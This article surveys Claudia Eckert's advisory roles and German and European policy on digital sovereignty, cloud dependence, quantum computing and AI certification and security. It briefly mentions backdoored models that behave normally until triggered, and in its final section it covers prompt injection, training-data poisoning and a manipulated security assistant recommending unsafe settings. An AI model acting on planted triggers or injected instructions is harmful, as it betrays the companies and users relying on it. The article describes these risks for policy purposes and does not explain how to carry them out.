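# Claudia Eckert on digital sovereignty and AI security policy in Germany and Europe

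## Who Claudia Eckert is and whom she advises

Claudia Eckert is a German computer scientist who specialises in IT security. She directs the Fraunhofer Institute for Applied and Integrated Security (AISEC) in Garching near Munich, part of the Fraunhofer Society, Germany's main organisation for applied research. She also holds the chair in IT security at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), and since 1 July 2025 she has been president of acatech, the national academy of engineering. She has also spent years on committees that advise the federal and Bavarian governments. Many of her arguments about Europe's dependence on foreign chips, cloud services and artificial intelligence come from that work.

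She argues that Germany and Europe cannot afford to develop all the digital technology they need and will go on importing most of it. They therefore need people and laboratories able to judge what they import, rules for using it where a failure would be dangerous, and their own alternatives where dependence is worst. This argument is closely related to her own research on methods for assessing and improving the security of products, networks and infrastructure.

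### The federal bodies

The Scientific Working Group of the National Cyber Security Council first developed the argument. Federal ministries, the states and business discuss cybersecurity policy in the council, and the working group has given it scientific advice since October 2018. The group's paper *Technologische Souveränität* (2019) lists seven members, six of them professors with posts elsewhere, and names Eckert as main author. The members write short papers with recommendations that ministries don't have to follow.

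acatech is a much larger affair. It advises politicians and the public on technology under a mandate from the federal government and the state of Bavaria, as Fraunhofer AISEC's *acatech Executive Committee elects Claudia Eckert as President of the German Academy* explains. The federal and state governments fund it, and it also takes donations and project money. Like the working group, it can recommend but not decide. Eckert joined as a member in 2010 and entered the executive board in 2014, and the board elected her president unanimously in May 2025, according to TUM's *Claudia Eckert becomes President of the National Academy of Science and Engineering* (2025). Strictly speaking she is one of two presidents. She represents science, and a second president represents industry. Since 1 April 2026 that has been Siegfried Russwurm, a former Siemens board member who chairs the supervisory board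 of the steel and engineering group thyssenkrupp. acatech (2026), announcing the change, put the academy's membership at more than 700 and counted over 100 companies and institutions in its Senate, the assembly through which business takes part.

As president of acatech, Eckert also co-chairs the steering committee of Plattform Lernende Systeme ("Learning Systems Platform"), a federal network of around 200 AI experts from research, business and civil society. The research ministry funds the network, and its office is at acatech. The research minister and the president of acatech have chaired the committee together since the network began in 2017, so Eckert took over as co-chair in July 2025 alongside Dorothee Bär, the current minister. She had belonged to the network's working group on IT security, privacy, law and ethics since 2017, as Plattform Lernende Systeme noted when the two took office.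 The members write position papers and set out policy options. *KI verantwortlich gestalten*, the network's progress report for 2024 and 2025, calls it an "independent broker". That description is slightly awkward for a body co-led by a serving minister, though it may fit the working groups that write the papers.

In a smaller federal role, she also sits unpaid on the scientific advisory board of the Cyberagentur, a federal agency that commissions long-range security research. She helps to assess research ideas critically, according to Cyberagentur's *A strong voice for innovation and cyber security*. Cyberagentur's *Scientific Advisory Board* also lists Claudia Plattner, president of the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the national cybersecurity agency. Eckert also joined the "Cyberweisen", a panel of security researchers modelled on Germany's council of economic experts.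 According to TUM's *Claudia Eckert joins Council of Cyber Experts*, a cybersecurity association in Bonn, not the government, set up the panel.

### Bavaria

Her best-documented state role is on the Bavarian AI Council, or KI-Rat. The Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Staatsregierung etabliert hochkarätig besetzten KI-Rat* (2020) records its founding session on 22 December 2020. The state ministries for science, economic affairs and digital affairs appointed 21 members who live and work in Bavaria to draw up guidelines for a new state AI agency and offer politicians ideas for Bavaria's AI strategy.

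Eckert was a member of the Bayerischer KI-Rat, Bavaria's AI council, from the early 2020s until at least mid-2025. *AI Made in Bavaria*, an undated brochure from the council's early years, includes an entry on her. She also appears on a slide dated 28 November 2024 from BIHK (2024), the umbrella body of the state's chambers of commerce, and Fraunhofer AISEC still listed the council among her current posts when it announced her election at acatech. These sources do not show whether she was a member at the council's first session or is one now.

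The council's influence seems to have been modest at first. In December 2023 Fabian Mehring, then newly appointed as Bavaria's digital minister, told its members that he wanted them to stop being a think tank that analyses challenges and start showing him concrete solutions. The Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Bayerns Digitalminister Mehring will einzigartige Expertise des Bayerischen KI-Rats stärker nutzen* (2023) reports this as a compliment to the council's expertise, but the request suggests that he was not already getting concrete advice.

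Her other Bavarian roles served companies more than ministers. The brochure lists her as spokesperson of both the coordinating group and the IT security arm of Zentrum Digitalisierung.Bayern, a state platform for research, cooperation and start-ups. Bayern Innovativ's *Cybersecurity*, a page with events from October 2025, names her as the academic spokesperson of a network that helps firms, mostly small and medium-sized ones, protect themselves. The state economics ministry funds the network.

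The official record contains little about what Eckert told Bavarian ministers. At a public Cybersecurity Day in Munich on 29 January 2025, she discussed technical questions with Martin Schöffel, state secretary in the finance ministry. The state government's account (Bayerische Staatsregierung, *Cybersecurity Day 2025 in München*, 2025) quotes Schöffel at some length but doesn't quote Eckert. She was also not among the eight experts at the state parliament's hearing on IT security that November, although the list of questions included digital sovereignty.

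### Three ways to depend on a cloud provider

At that hearing, Holger Blumberg described the dependence from inside a company. He had run IT for 14 years at Krones, a Bavarian maker of bottling machinery, and told the committee that "we all" depend on large American companies for cloud platforms. He saw practically no European suppliers for some specialised software, such as the design programs that machine builders use. He also described a firm in eastern Bavaria with 200 employees and only one person looking after its computers. The transcript is in the Bayerischer Landtag's *IT-Sicherheit in der bayerischen Wirtschaft* (2025).

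A firm of this size might store its design drawings, customer records and production schedules in a Frankfurt data centre run by a US hyperscaler (a very large cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google). The Working Group lumps several dangers together in its passage on cloud platforms, but the firm faces three separate ones, and a measure that helps against one may do nothing about the others.

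Foreign access to the data comes up most often in the German debate. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities with a valid legal order can require a US provider to hand over data in its possession, custody or control, wherever it is stored. Storing the data in Frankfurt therefore gives no protection by itself. European data protection law restricts such transfers, and a provider can ask a US court to weigh the conflict, but it may still face US penalties if it refuses. Encryption helps if only the firm holds the keys, because the provider then cannot hand over anything readable. But a cloud service often has to read the data to do anything useful with it.

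The firm can also lose the service because of a technical failure, an attack, or a trade dispute or sanctions that oblige the provider to stop serving certain customers. In 2019, the Working Group warned of a "kill switch" in mobile network equipment, a hidden function that would let the manufacturer turn it off. The state parliament raised a milder version of this concern when it asked its experts whether companies' emergency plans allow for the sudden loss of cloud services from outside Europe. Encryption does not prevent such a loss, so the firm needs copies of its data elsewhere and a way to work while the service is down.

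Finally, the firm may be unable to switch providers, a problem known as lock-in. Its data may be in formats that other providers cannot read, and its daily work may depend on functions that only this provider offers. The Working Group called moving data to another infrastructure "difficult to impossible". A company with one IT employee could be unable to do it even where it is technically feasible. Lock-in also makes the other two dangers worse, because a customer who cannot leave has no good way to respond to a new US law or a sudden price rise.

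Buying from a European provider removes only some of these risks. It puts the data largely out of reach of the CLOUD Act, as long as the provider has no significant American business. But a European data centre can fail too, and a European company has the same commercial reasons to make it hard for customers to leave. Much of the political talk about sovereignty is about where a provider has its headquarters, which mainly affects access to data and the risk of politically ordered shutdowns.

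### Two definitions of sovereignty

In 2019 the Working Group used the term technological sovereignty, which it defined, for a state, as self-determination and independence from influence by third parties. It did not read this definition strictly, which would have ruled out every importing country. Instead it listed what sovereignty requires in practice: the ability to judge whether a technology could seriously impair sovereignty and which alternatives are available, the skill to use foreign technology while keeping dependencies controllable, domestic alternatives in key areas, early work on future technologies, and regulation for sensitive uses. All of these except regulation are abilities or the means of acquiring them.

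France and Germany published a joint definition of digital sovereignty, based on abilities, on 17 June 2026. Officials from the German digital ministry (BMDS), the Chancellery and the French economic administration drafted it. BMDS's *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (2026) describes digital sovereignty as the "capability and capacity to develop, provide, use, adapt and control digital technologies". These abilities are meant to let the EU, a state, a public administration or a private organisation act independently and keep the final decision over its own affairs. A company can therefore be more or less sovereign, whereas the 2019 definition covered only states.

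The governments then break the idea into six dimensions:

- the power to enforce one's own conditions by legal, economic and political means
- the capability to design, deploy and use technology
- the creation of economic value in Europe
- the protection of data
- the ability to replace systems and connect them with others
- resilient infrastructure

The dimensions cover all three of the cloud customer's problems: foreign access under enforcement and data protection, loss of service under infrastructure, and lock-in under replaceability. The third dimension goes beyond these problems and measures how much of a product's value, research and skilled employment is located in the EU. That is industrial policy, and a service could score well on it while still being easy to shut down. The Working Group also wanted industrial policy, but as a means of improving security, and it did not include the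 location of jobs in the definition.

The joint text also allows strength in one dimension to make up for weakness in another, depending on the context. That is sensible for a canteen's ordering system but worrying for patient records. The text partly addresses this by calling for stricter requirements where the risk is higher, but it gives no formula for the trade-off. It favours providers with a parent company in the EU and accepts some from "trusted" partner countries, which it describes by their respect for human rights, democracy, the rule of law and data protection but does not name. The definition therefore leaves open whether an American hyperscaler could qualify, which is the question that matters most to the firm with its drawings in Frankfurt. The text is not legally binding, does not oblige anyone to spend money, and leaves out defence and national security.

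Both definitions reject cutting Europe off from foreign technology, but official bodies do not all use the words in the same way. *Technologische Souveränität strategisch sichern* (2025), from the Rat für technologische Souveränität, a council that advises the federal research ministry, describes technological sovereignty as the ability to guarantee access to key technologies at all times. A country with a secure supply of foreign chips could meet that standard without being able to check any of them for back doors, but it would not meet the Working Group's standard.

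### Whose view is it?

Because so many committees are involved, the best evidence of Eckert's own views is what she says under her own name in interviews, talks and signed statements. In the AI Council's brochure, for instance, she says she is working towards trustworthy AI "made in Bavaria" and hopes to shape worldwide quality standards for AI systems from there.

Papers that name her as an author come next. They are usually more detailed than an interview, but co-authors negotiate the wording, and being the main author of a seven-person paper does not make every sentence hers. Sometimes the two kinds of evidence support each other. The 2019 paper argues that whoever develops the standards for testing AI can influence which products succeed, and recommends that Germany take the lead. She makes much the same point alone in the brochure, so it is safe to call this her view.

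Statements by bodies she leads are weaker evidence of her own views. Many members and a co-president from industry may have had a say in an acatech position before publication. It shows what she is prepared to represent as president, which may differ from what she would have written herself.

Eckert's advice can also affect Fraunhofer's funding. Fraunhofer institutes depend partly on public base funding and partly on research contracts, many from public bodies, and Eckert regularly recommends more public research on security. The 2019 paper, for example, notes that two federal ministries had already given substantial support to Fraunhofer's work on secure data exchange, and urges the government to protect that investment by building the results into GAIA-X, a European cloud project. The paper's main author ran a Fraunhofer institute, as did another member of the group, Michael Waidner. The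 list of members at the end gives their names but not their employers.

The AI Council's brochure lists three supervisory board seats for Eckert: the machine-tool maker TRUMPF, the armed forces' IT company BWI, and Bundesdruckerei, the state-owned company that produces German identity cards. The 2019 paper calls for more investment in digital identity cards, but the brochure is undated, so it is unclear whether she already held the Bundesdruckerei seat then.

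These ties are a good reason to look for support for the recommendations from people who would gain nothing from the spending, but the recommendations could still be right. If Germany's existing laboratories cannot reliably find a hidden function in an imported network component, that is a problem no matter who receives the money to fix it, and the people best able to identify it probably work in such laboratories.

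## The case for technological sovereignty, 2019 to 2022

The Working Group called for better laboratories as part of a programme it set out in December 2019 and updated in June 2022. Eckert was lead author both times, and only one of the other six members changed between the two versions. The programme is the group's position, though she probably did more than anyone else to shape it.

In the 2019 paper, the group started from users' growing dependence on technology companies, many of them outside Europe. Connected devices, cloud services and AI systems were moving into every part of life, including critical infrastructure, and each made its users more reliant on the company that built or ran it.

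The group ruled out ending the dependence by building everything at home, which it considered unaffordable, so it asked for skills, alternatives, rules and early research instead. The ability to judge imports matters most, because a government that can't tell a dangerous import from a harmless one doesn't know which alternatives to pay for or which uses to regulate.

The group did not estimate the cost of full independence or of its own programme, and it named five key fields without explaining how it had chosen them. Hardly anyone disputes that Europe cannot build everything, so the practical disagreement is about how much it should build, and the paper offers little guidance on that question.

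### Chips, clouds and mobile networks

Flaws in a chip can defeat any protection in the software that runs on it. The group cited Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws that let attackers read data the chip should have kept separate. It also worried about deliberate back doors, which a buyer can hardly rule out when the design is secret. Germany could already produce certified security controllers, separate chips for sensitive functions. But an extra chip is too big or too expensive for many products, which still need an ordinary processor for their main work.

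The group's remedy was RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor carries out. Designers can publish RISC-V chip designs for anyone to inspect, much as programmers do with Linux code. The group expected mature open designs for simple microcontrollers in the medium term and for more powerful processors later. To make small production runs affordable, it suggested that companies share the costly masks used in chipmaking. The Europractice programme for universities had shown that sharing could cut costs to between 5 and 10 percent of the usual level.

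An open design does not guarantee that the factory built the chip as designed, so the group also wanted tools to check every production step and the finished chip, which is probably the harder part. Openness would not automatically give Europe a lead, since Google had announced its own open security chip using RISC-V a month earlier.

For cloud services, the group backed Gaia-X and ruled out building a European rival to the hyperscalers from scratch. Gaia-X, which had officially started that October, was meant to create "virtual hyperscalers", networks of existing and new providers. Providers would need certification to join, and common standards would make it easier for customers to move their data. The group wanted the government to support these networks until they became profitable, and to run public services on them.

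Huawei and Cisco were among the dominant suppliers of 5G equipment, and the group considered the market share of the European firms Nokia and Ericsson comparatively small. It expected this dependence to grow as companies built private 5G networks on factory sites and sent their production data through them. End-to-end encryption would make some hidden back doors useless, but it would not disable a kill switch.

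Germany had strong research groups in Bochum, Darmstadt, Karlsruhe, Saarbrücken and Munich, but the group judged their methods insufficient for the task. It called for more test laboratories, financially independent of industry, and for compulsory certification of critical components. It also wanted checks to continue while equipment was in use, because a single test before installation cannot account for later changes to a system. Such monitoring looks for departures from expected behaviour, so it would not detect a kill switch that had not been activated. The laboratory would have to find the switch beforehand, and an operator would still be wise to have a second supplier.

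### Why opaque AI counts as a loss of sovereignty

The group's argument about AI is mostly about what users can know, whereas its concern with chips and networks was who made them. Companies and public authorities increasingly base decisions on machine learning results, but they usually cannot trace how a system reached a result or check the quality of its training data. The group called this a "dangerous dependence" that threatens the freedom of companies and the state to make their own decisions.

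This bears on sovereignty because the group defines it as self-determination. An organisation can only decide for itself if it can weigh the advice it receives and reject bad advice. Suppose a grid operator uses software to forecast tomorrow's electricity demand. If the training data contained no very cold winters, or if someone had tampered with it, the forecast would still look ordinary to the operator. The operator would make the final decision, but whoever chose the data and trained the model would already have shaped much of it.

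By this reasoning, a model from Munich could be as much of a threat as one from California, because its results may be just as hard to explain. Buying European AI would therefore not solve the problem by itself. The group did not separate this problem from dependence on foreign suppliers. The two do overlap, since German authorities can more easily force a German company to open its records than an American or Chinese one.

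An AI system that nobody can fully explain might still deserve trust if it has a good record. Doctors prescribe some drugs on this basis, because trials show that they work even where nobody fully understands how. This reasoning is reasonable for ordinary errors, but a good record is poor evidence of safety when an attacker may have trained the model to behave normally until it receives a particular input. The group wanted security goals for both reliable operation and resistance to attack, which in principle covers both cases.

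When the group wrote, there were no certification methods or test procedures for complex AI systems. It thought isolated projects would achieve little and asked for a coordinated approach. Experts would first have to agree on security goals for AI, which did not yet exist. They would then turn the general recommendations of expert commissions into requirements that a testing organisation could check, and define levels of criticality so that more dangerous uses faced stricter tests. Developers would need technical guidelines, and individual industries their own test catalogues. The group said the government should eventually require certified AI in critical infrastructure.

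Certification allows the grid operator to rely on an independent laboratory with no product to sell, instead of the supplier's word. It does not make the model explainable, and the operator still depends on someone else's judgement. Certification works only if the laboratory can find the faults, and the group itself said that the methods were still missing.

### Early work on 6G and quantum computers

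The group's last field covered technologies in which Europe might still influence the standards. The group wanted heavy investment in 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, so that Germany would not have to chase international developments as it had with 5G. It expected 6G to be in wide use within eight to ten years.

Quantum computers can solve certain problems that ordinary computers cannot handle in practice. A large enough one could break nearly all the public-key encryption in use in 2019, including the methods that protect most secure internet connections. The group therefore recommended that planning start immediately for the move to encryption that resists quantum computers, especially for data that must stay protected for 30, 50 or 100 years. This is the most urgent part of its advice on future technologies, and it applies whether or not Germany builds its own quantum computer.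 The group also saw an opportunity for German software that would connect quantum computers securely to ordinary cloud services.

### The 2022 update

The working group, publishing under its German name (Wissenschaftliche Arbeitsgruppe Nationaler Cyber-Sicherheitsrat, 2022), reaffirmed all these recommendations after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. By then it had more evidence of dependence. Germany's expert commission on research and innovation had found that Chinese manufacturers were among the main suppliers in 9 of 13 key technology fields, and shortages of chips and raw materials had delayed or stopped production at car makers and machine builders.

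The group also wrote that its 2019 paper had shown that protectionism could not be the political goal. This summary is generous, because the 2019 paper asked the government to protect makers of security-critical products from foreign takeover, to use public contracts to create a home market for national security products, and to adapt tender rules "in the national interest". In 2022 the group again wanted procurement to give more weight to national interests. These proposals favour domestic companies, although they would not close the German market, and a state may have good reasons to choose its own encryption supplier. The group did not explain where legitimate security policy ends and protectionism begins.

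The group praised German and European programmes for trustworthy electronics, funding for Gaia-X and 6G, new AI centres, a quantum computing programme and the first attempts to certify AI, and classed them all as developing key or future technologies. It listed no comparable progress on independent laboratories or rules for critical uses, and called for both again. Governments had apparently found it easier to fund new technology than to build the capacity to check imports.

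The war in Ukraine shifted the emphasis towards resilience, the ability to contain an attack, keep basic functions running and recover. Attackers had prepared their operations against Ukraine long in advance by placing malicious code that would later let them into banks, telephone companies or energy suppliers. Ukraine was well prepared to detect and repel such attacks early. The group concluded that Germany must also protect organisations that matter to the economy and the state but do not legally count as critical infrastructure.

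It recommended two technical approaches in particular, zero trust and confidential computing. Under zero trust, a network checks every request for access, even from a device already inside it, so an intruder who gets into one computer cannot easily reach the rest. Confidential computing processes data in a protected area of the chip that the cloud provider cannot read. But customers must trust the company that designed the chip, so the problem partly moves from the cloud provider back to the hardware.

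Deepfakes, fabricated recordings that convincingly imitate a person's voice or face, were a new topic. The group recommended research on automatic detection, free services for checking suspicious material, proof of origin attached to genuine recordings, and rules requiring social media platforms to delete deepfakes they identify. It argued that disinformation threatens a country's ability to make sovereign political decisions. The threat may be serious, but including it stretches the original idea of technological sovereignty, because deepfakes could still spread in a country that controlled all its own technology and tested imported components.

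### What became of Gaia-X

Gaia-X now has more than 300 members. Soldavini, in *Europe's big bet on the cloud remains without a data centre*, describes a working system of rules, with "digital clearing houses" in several countries that verify participants' identities and compliance. Gaia-X has built no data centre and sells no cloud services. This disappoints anyone who expected a European cloud, but the Working Group had never asked for new infrastructure.

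The group had wanted networks of providers that could offer an alternative to the hyperscalers, but progress has been poor. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70 percent of the EU cloud market, and the share of European providers has fallen to 13 percent, according to a European Parliament study cited in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, quoted by Fraunhofer ISST, Mario Draghi judged that Gaia-X and similar alliances had so far produced "minimal" results.

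Ulrich Ahle, then chief executive of Gaia-X, disagreed with the critics and argued in *Gaia-X Lives* that the project was already showing results. But according to ITPro's *CIOs wrestle with Europe's new digital sovereignty approach*, he admitted at a Gaia-X summit that adoption remained thin, although he counted more than 150 implementation projects.

The American hyperscalers have joined Gaia-X. The journal article *European ambitions captured by American clouds* (2026) calls this a paradox, since Gaia-X was supposed to contest their dominance. An interviewee in AI Now Institute's *Why Europe's Cloud Ambitions Have Failed* said that competition rules left no choice but to admit everyone. The Working Group had also wanted to connect providers already on the market if they were certified, but certification does not exempt an American company from the CLOUD Act.

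Gaia-X reserves its highest sovereignty level for providers with headquarters in the EU. Ahle estimated that this level covers about 10 percent of uses, such as defence and critical infrastructure, and that hyperscalers could serve the other 90 percent, according to Channel Dive's *Gaia-X warns US hyperscalers about selling sovereignty*. This is close to the Working Group's idea of developing alternatives only where dependence is most dangerous. If his estimate is roughly right, a small European market share could be compatible with the group's aims, provided that European providers serve the sensitive 10 percent.

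Gaia-X's funding and direction are now uncertain. In October 2026 Ulrich Ahle said that data spaces, the shared systems through which companies exchange data under common rules, must survive when public funding ends, according to El Español's *Ulrich Ahle (Gaia-X)* (2026). The Working Group had foreseen a difficult period before profitability, but perhaps not that it would last seven years. El Español's *Gaia-X relega su gran promesa de interconectar los espacios de datos* (2026) reports that in November, under a new chief executive, Gaia-X was giving less priority to connecting data spaces with one another and planned to concentrate on AI agents in 2027. This is a bad sign for the group's aims, because customers locked into one system need connections to others. In July 2026 the acatech Foundation had agreed to work with Gaia-X on putting data spaces into practice, as Daily Squib's *Bringing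 data spaces into practice* (2026) announced, but that was the foundation's decision and not a statement by Eckert.

ApeiroRA, a newer project led by the German software company SAP, is closer to the technical side of the 2022 recommendations. SAP and its partners are developing an open-source blueprint for linking large data centres with small ones near the source of the data, such as a factory or wind turbine, across different providers. Eckert's institute AISEC contributes zero trust and confidential computing, according to Fraunhofer's *Souveräne Cloud-Edge-Services für Europas technologische Unabhängigkeit* (2026). In the same publication, Heinrich Pettenpohl of AISEC's partner institute ISST says that Europe has fallen behind in the global public cloud market but not in these smaller data centres.

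The results go to NeoNephos, an open-source foundation within Linux Foundation Europe. BWI, the armed forces' IT company, joined it as a leading member in March 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *NeoNephos Foundation Welcomes BWI GmbH, SUSE LLC, and Fraunhofer ISST as Members* (2026). This is encouraging because BWI could be a demanding customer as well as a supporter. But a blueprint reduces dependence only when someone uses it to run services, and Fraunhofer still describes its own part as development and prototypes.

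The European Commission has begun to create the public-sector demand that the group called for in 2019. Ströbele Romero reports that in April 2026 the Commission awarded its own cloud contracts to four consortia of mostly European providers, and that it wants other public bodies to follow. The Commission's draft Cloud and AI Development Act defines four levels of sovereign cloud for such purchases, but member states and the European Parliament still have to negotiate it.

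### The 100-qubit target

The quantum programme praised in the 2022 update had a goal that is easier to check, which was to produce a competitive German quantum computer within five years of 2021. The machine was to have at least 100 individually controllable qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and a design that could grow to at least 500. The research ministry chose nine consortia with 94 partners and gave them €304 million for five kinds of hardware (Molina Vogelsang, Mittenzwei and colleagues, *Quantencomputing in Deutschland*, 2026).

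The best-funded consortium, QSolid, received €67 million but was never on course to reach 100 qubits by the deadline. It had a 10-qubit machine at the halfway point and aimed for 30 qubits by 2026, according to The Quantum Insider's *Fraunhofer IPMS and Partners Announce 10-Qubit Quantum Computer Prototype*. In November 2025 three companies began a two-week test of its computer, becoming the first users from outside the Jülich research centre, according to idw's *QSolid Quantum Computer Now Accessible to External Users* (2025).

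Two machines at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich come closer to the target. Euro-Q-Exa started in February 2026 with 54 qubits. LRZ's *First European quantum computer for Germany* lists an additional 150-qubit system for the end of 2026, although a European commissioner quoted there expects the upgrade in early 2027. Euro-Q-Exa's manufacturer, IQM, is Finnish, so the machine would satisfy a European definition of sovereignty more easily than a target for a German computer. The conference abstract *Building a 1000-Qubit Neutral Atom Quantum Processor for High-Performance Computing Centers* describes the other machine, from the German company planqc, as a 1,000-qubit processor deployed at the centre. If it can control at least 100 of those qubits individually and reliably, Germany has a good claim to have met the target, though it is unclear whether any of the nine consortia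 has done so.

A qubit count is a weak measure because qubits make errors, so a large unreliable machine may be less useful than a small reliable one. Molina Vogelsang and colleagues found that no kind of quantum hardware was ready for the market. Germany ranks third in the world for research publications on quantum hardware, but universities and research institutes account for about 80 percent of the country's activity in the field. Molina Vogelsang and colleagues work at another Fraunhofer institute and received money from the same ministry programme, which makes their caution more persuasive.

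The government has since changed the goal. According to *Germany plans to set standards in quantum technology* (2026), it wants at least two error-corrected quantum computers at a leading European level by 2030, under the High-Tech Agenda, the federal programme for key technologies. This goal is a better test of usefulness than the number of qubits. The agenda also narrows the funding to three kinds of hardware, although nobody can be sure yet which kind will work best.

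### AI certification after seven years

The group had expected the first steps towards AI certification to have effects in the short to medium term. The EU's AI Act of 2024 includes several of the elements the group had wanted. It sorts uses of AI by risk and sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. Suppliers must also check and document the quality of their training data, which partly answers the group's complaint that users cannot examine the data themselves.

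Those duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay, to at least eight years after the group's paper, supports its warning that AI certification would be slow and difficult, but not its hope for early results. General-purpose language models have since made certification harder, because one model can serve thousands of uses, more than any test catalogue can cover.

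The Act also lets suppliers of AI that performs safety functions in electricity, gas or water supply assess their own systems, although the group most wanted outside checks in this area. A grid operator that wants an independent laboratory's opinion will still have to ask for one when it buys the software.

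## Cybersecurity strategy and generative AI, 2022 to 2025

While the Working Group was updating its programme in 2022, Eckert was also leading an acatech project on Germany's defences against cyberattacks. acatech published the result on 29 November 2022, with the English title *Cybersecurity. Current Situation and Future Challenges*. Eckert and Reinhard Ploss, then acatech's president, edited the paper and wrote it with two acatech staff members. The project group included people from Siemens Healthineers, the chipmaker Infineon and the security company genua, and it consulted a BSI official. Papers in this series are the responsibility of their authors and present their views, not acatech's.

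In *Cybersicherheit*, Eckert and Ploss concluded that Germany already knew most of what it needed to do but wasn't doing it. Criminals tend to pick easy targets, such as badly configured systems or software with unfixed flaws. Small companies and municipalities often lacked the staff and knowledge to fix these weaknesses. When attackers encrypted the files of Anhalt-Bitterfeld, a rural district in eastern Germany, the district could no longer pay social benefits, and the damage came to about €2 million. German security research was strong, but its results were slow to reach the people who needed them.

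Their main recommendations were:

| Problem | Recommendation | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Even federal authorities rarely use zero trust | A timetable for public bodies, like the 2024 deadline for US federal agencies | Federal government |
| 75 federal authorities, committees and initiatives deal with cybersecurity | Fewer overlaps, clear missions, and a stronger BSI separate from the interior ministry | Federal government |
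| Buyers cannot judge which products are safe | A "permit list" of products that pass tests of their security, supply chain and exposure to political influence | Federal government, with independent testers |
| A few companies dominate many hardware and software markets | Tender rules that favour young European firms and open source, and foundations to maintain open-source software | Federal government and European partners |
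| Researchers who look for flaws risk prosecution | Legal protection for security research | Legislators |
| Researchers cannot use the BSI's data on attacks | A secure data room for vetted researchers | Federal government |
| Nobody has clear rules for stopping a massive attack | Rules for active defence | Federal government |
| Any protection can fail | Emergency operation, fast recovery and mechanical safeguards | Companies, above all operators of critical infrastructure |

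Like the certification proposed in 2019, the permit list would spare buyers from testing products themselves. But testing takes time and money, so the list might exclude the young European firms that the tender rules are meant to favour. Eckert and Ploss did not discuss this risk.

Eckert and Ploss wanted to separate the BSI from the interior ministry because of a conflict of interest. In its July 2022 cybersecurity agenda, the ministry had written of "managing" vulnerabilities. They suspected that the authorities did not intend to close every flaw they knew about, since investigators can also use open flaws. They also complained that the agenda was too vague, although they described their own list as a prompt for further work rather than a catalogue of measures.

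They insisted on distinguishing active defence from "hackbacks", or counterattacks after the event. They left open who should be in charge and how to deal with damage to third parties. That problem is still unsolved. When the government presented bills for a new security architecture in November 2026, Bitkom (2026), Germany's digital industry association, accepted that the state needed more power to act. But it warned that deep intervention in IT systems could create new security risks and burden companies that had nothing to do with an attack.

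For Eckert and Ploss, digital sovereignty means having at least one good alternative. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the BSI judged antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky to be untrustworthy. The judgment had no far-reaching consequences because many other antivirus programs were available. Cloud customers had no comparable choice. Eckert and Ploss argued that more sovereignty makes a higher level of security possible, but acknowledged that the hyperscalers are generally well protected against attacks. A company that leaves one for a less well-protected European provider may gain control over its data but become an easier target for criminals. Their argument therefore depends on alternatives being as well defended as the services they replace.

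### Minimum standards for companies

Eckert gave businesses much the same advice in a talk to the Munich chamber of commerce on 29 January 2025. *Entwicklungen im Bereich Cybersicherheit* (Eckert, 2025) takes its threat figures from a 2024 Bitkom survey, which found that data theft, espionage or sabotage had affected 91 percent of the companies asked, with estimated damage of €266.6 billion in Germany within twelve months. Of those companies, 65 percent saw cyberattacks as a threat to their existence, up from 52 percent in 2023 and 9 percent in 2021.

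These are the companies' own estimates, so they are a rough guide at best. The fear has also grown much faster than the damage, which Eckert and Ploss put at €223.5 billion for 2021.

The biggest threats were still ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), unauthorised access and phishing. Eckert argued that standard measures work against all of them, and that a company's real difficulty is to know which measures it needs and how to use them correctly. She thought that regulation provided good guidance here. From the EU's NIS2 directive on important sectors, the German BSI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on products with digital components, she derived seven minimum standards:

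- an inventory of systems and an assessment of their risks
- a process for finding, reporting and fixing vulnerabilities
- backups, emergency plans and recovery plans
- control of the software supply chain, including a list of the components in each product
- internal rules for passwords, access rights and the accounts of departing staff
- technical protection such as encryption, separate network areas and multi-factor login
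- tests and documents that prove compliance

Because the laws overlap, a company that meets these standards would satisfy many legal duties at once and be protected against ordinary attacks.

Eckert argued for automating this work because doing it by hand takes a lot of time. One AISEC tool produces a risk assessment for a simple connected device from a questionnaire. Others check cloud settings or look for mistakes in a program's use of encryption, and language models compare newly reported flaws with a company's products. For a firm with one person handling IT, such software may be the only realistic way to comply. But Eckert was recommending her own institute's tools, and her slides included no figures on their accuracy. Support for NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act was still in development in one of the main toolkits.

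### How language models change attacks and defence

In June 2025 the Scientific Working Group (Wissenschaftliche Arbeitsgruppe Nationaler Cyber-Sicherheitsrat, 2025) published a paper on generative AI and cybersecurity, again with Eckert as main author. Generative AI produces text, images or program code. A language model generates text by calculating which words are most likely to come next, so it can give a fluent but false answer when it has little training data on the topic.

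The group expected these models to let people with little expertise carry out complex attacks. Attackers could use them to generate malicious code that keeps changing to avoid detection, or to run large-scale phishing and disinformation campaigns. Several AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could divide an attack among themselves. Models could also help prepare attacks by gathering public information about a target and finding flaws in its systems. The group predicted that attacks would become drastically more frequent and more damaging.

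Some evidence already supports the prediction about phishing. At a press briefing in May 2026, Konrad Rieck, a security researcher at the Technical University of Berlin, described an experiment by his team. Personalised emails almost tripled the share of people who clicked on a link, according to Science Media Center Germany's *Wie verändert künstliche Intelligenz Cybersicherheit?* (2026). Many of those people might have stopped before entering a password. But the team used freely available models, so attackers don't need the newest ones for this.

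Companies that use language models also take on new weaknesses. Employees may type trade secrets into a chatbot, and a model may reveal personal data from its training. Attackers can manipulate a model's input (prompt injection) or its training data. Programmers may copy faulty code from a model without checking it. A manipulated security assistant could recommend unsafe settings, and the results of its scans would be very useful to an intruder. The group covered these dangers briefly. It said it would leave out the deliberate manipulation of AI because researchers had long studied it, but it still listed several examples.

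It gave more space to the benefits for defenders. Models can search large amounts of data for signs of an attack, trace its cause and do routine work that companies cannot find staff for. They can look for known flaws in programs supplied without source code, and suggest safer code to developers. They could also respond to attacks without waiting for a human. For that, the group wanted reliable data and decisions that people can trace, and it judged that AI did not yet understand cause and effect well enough.

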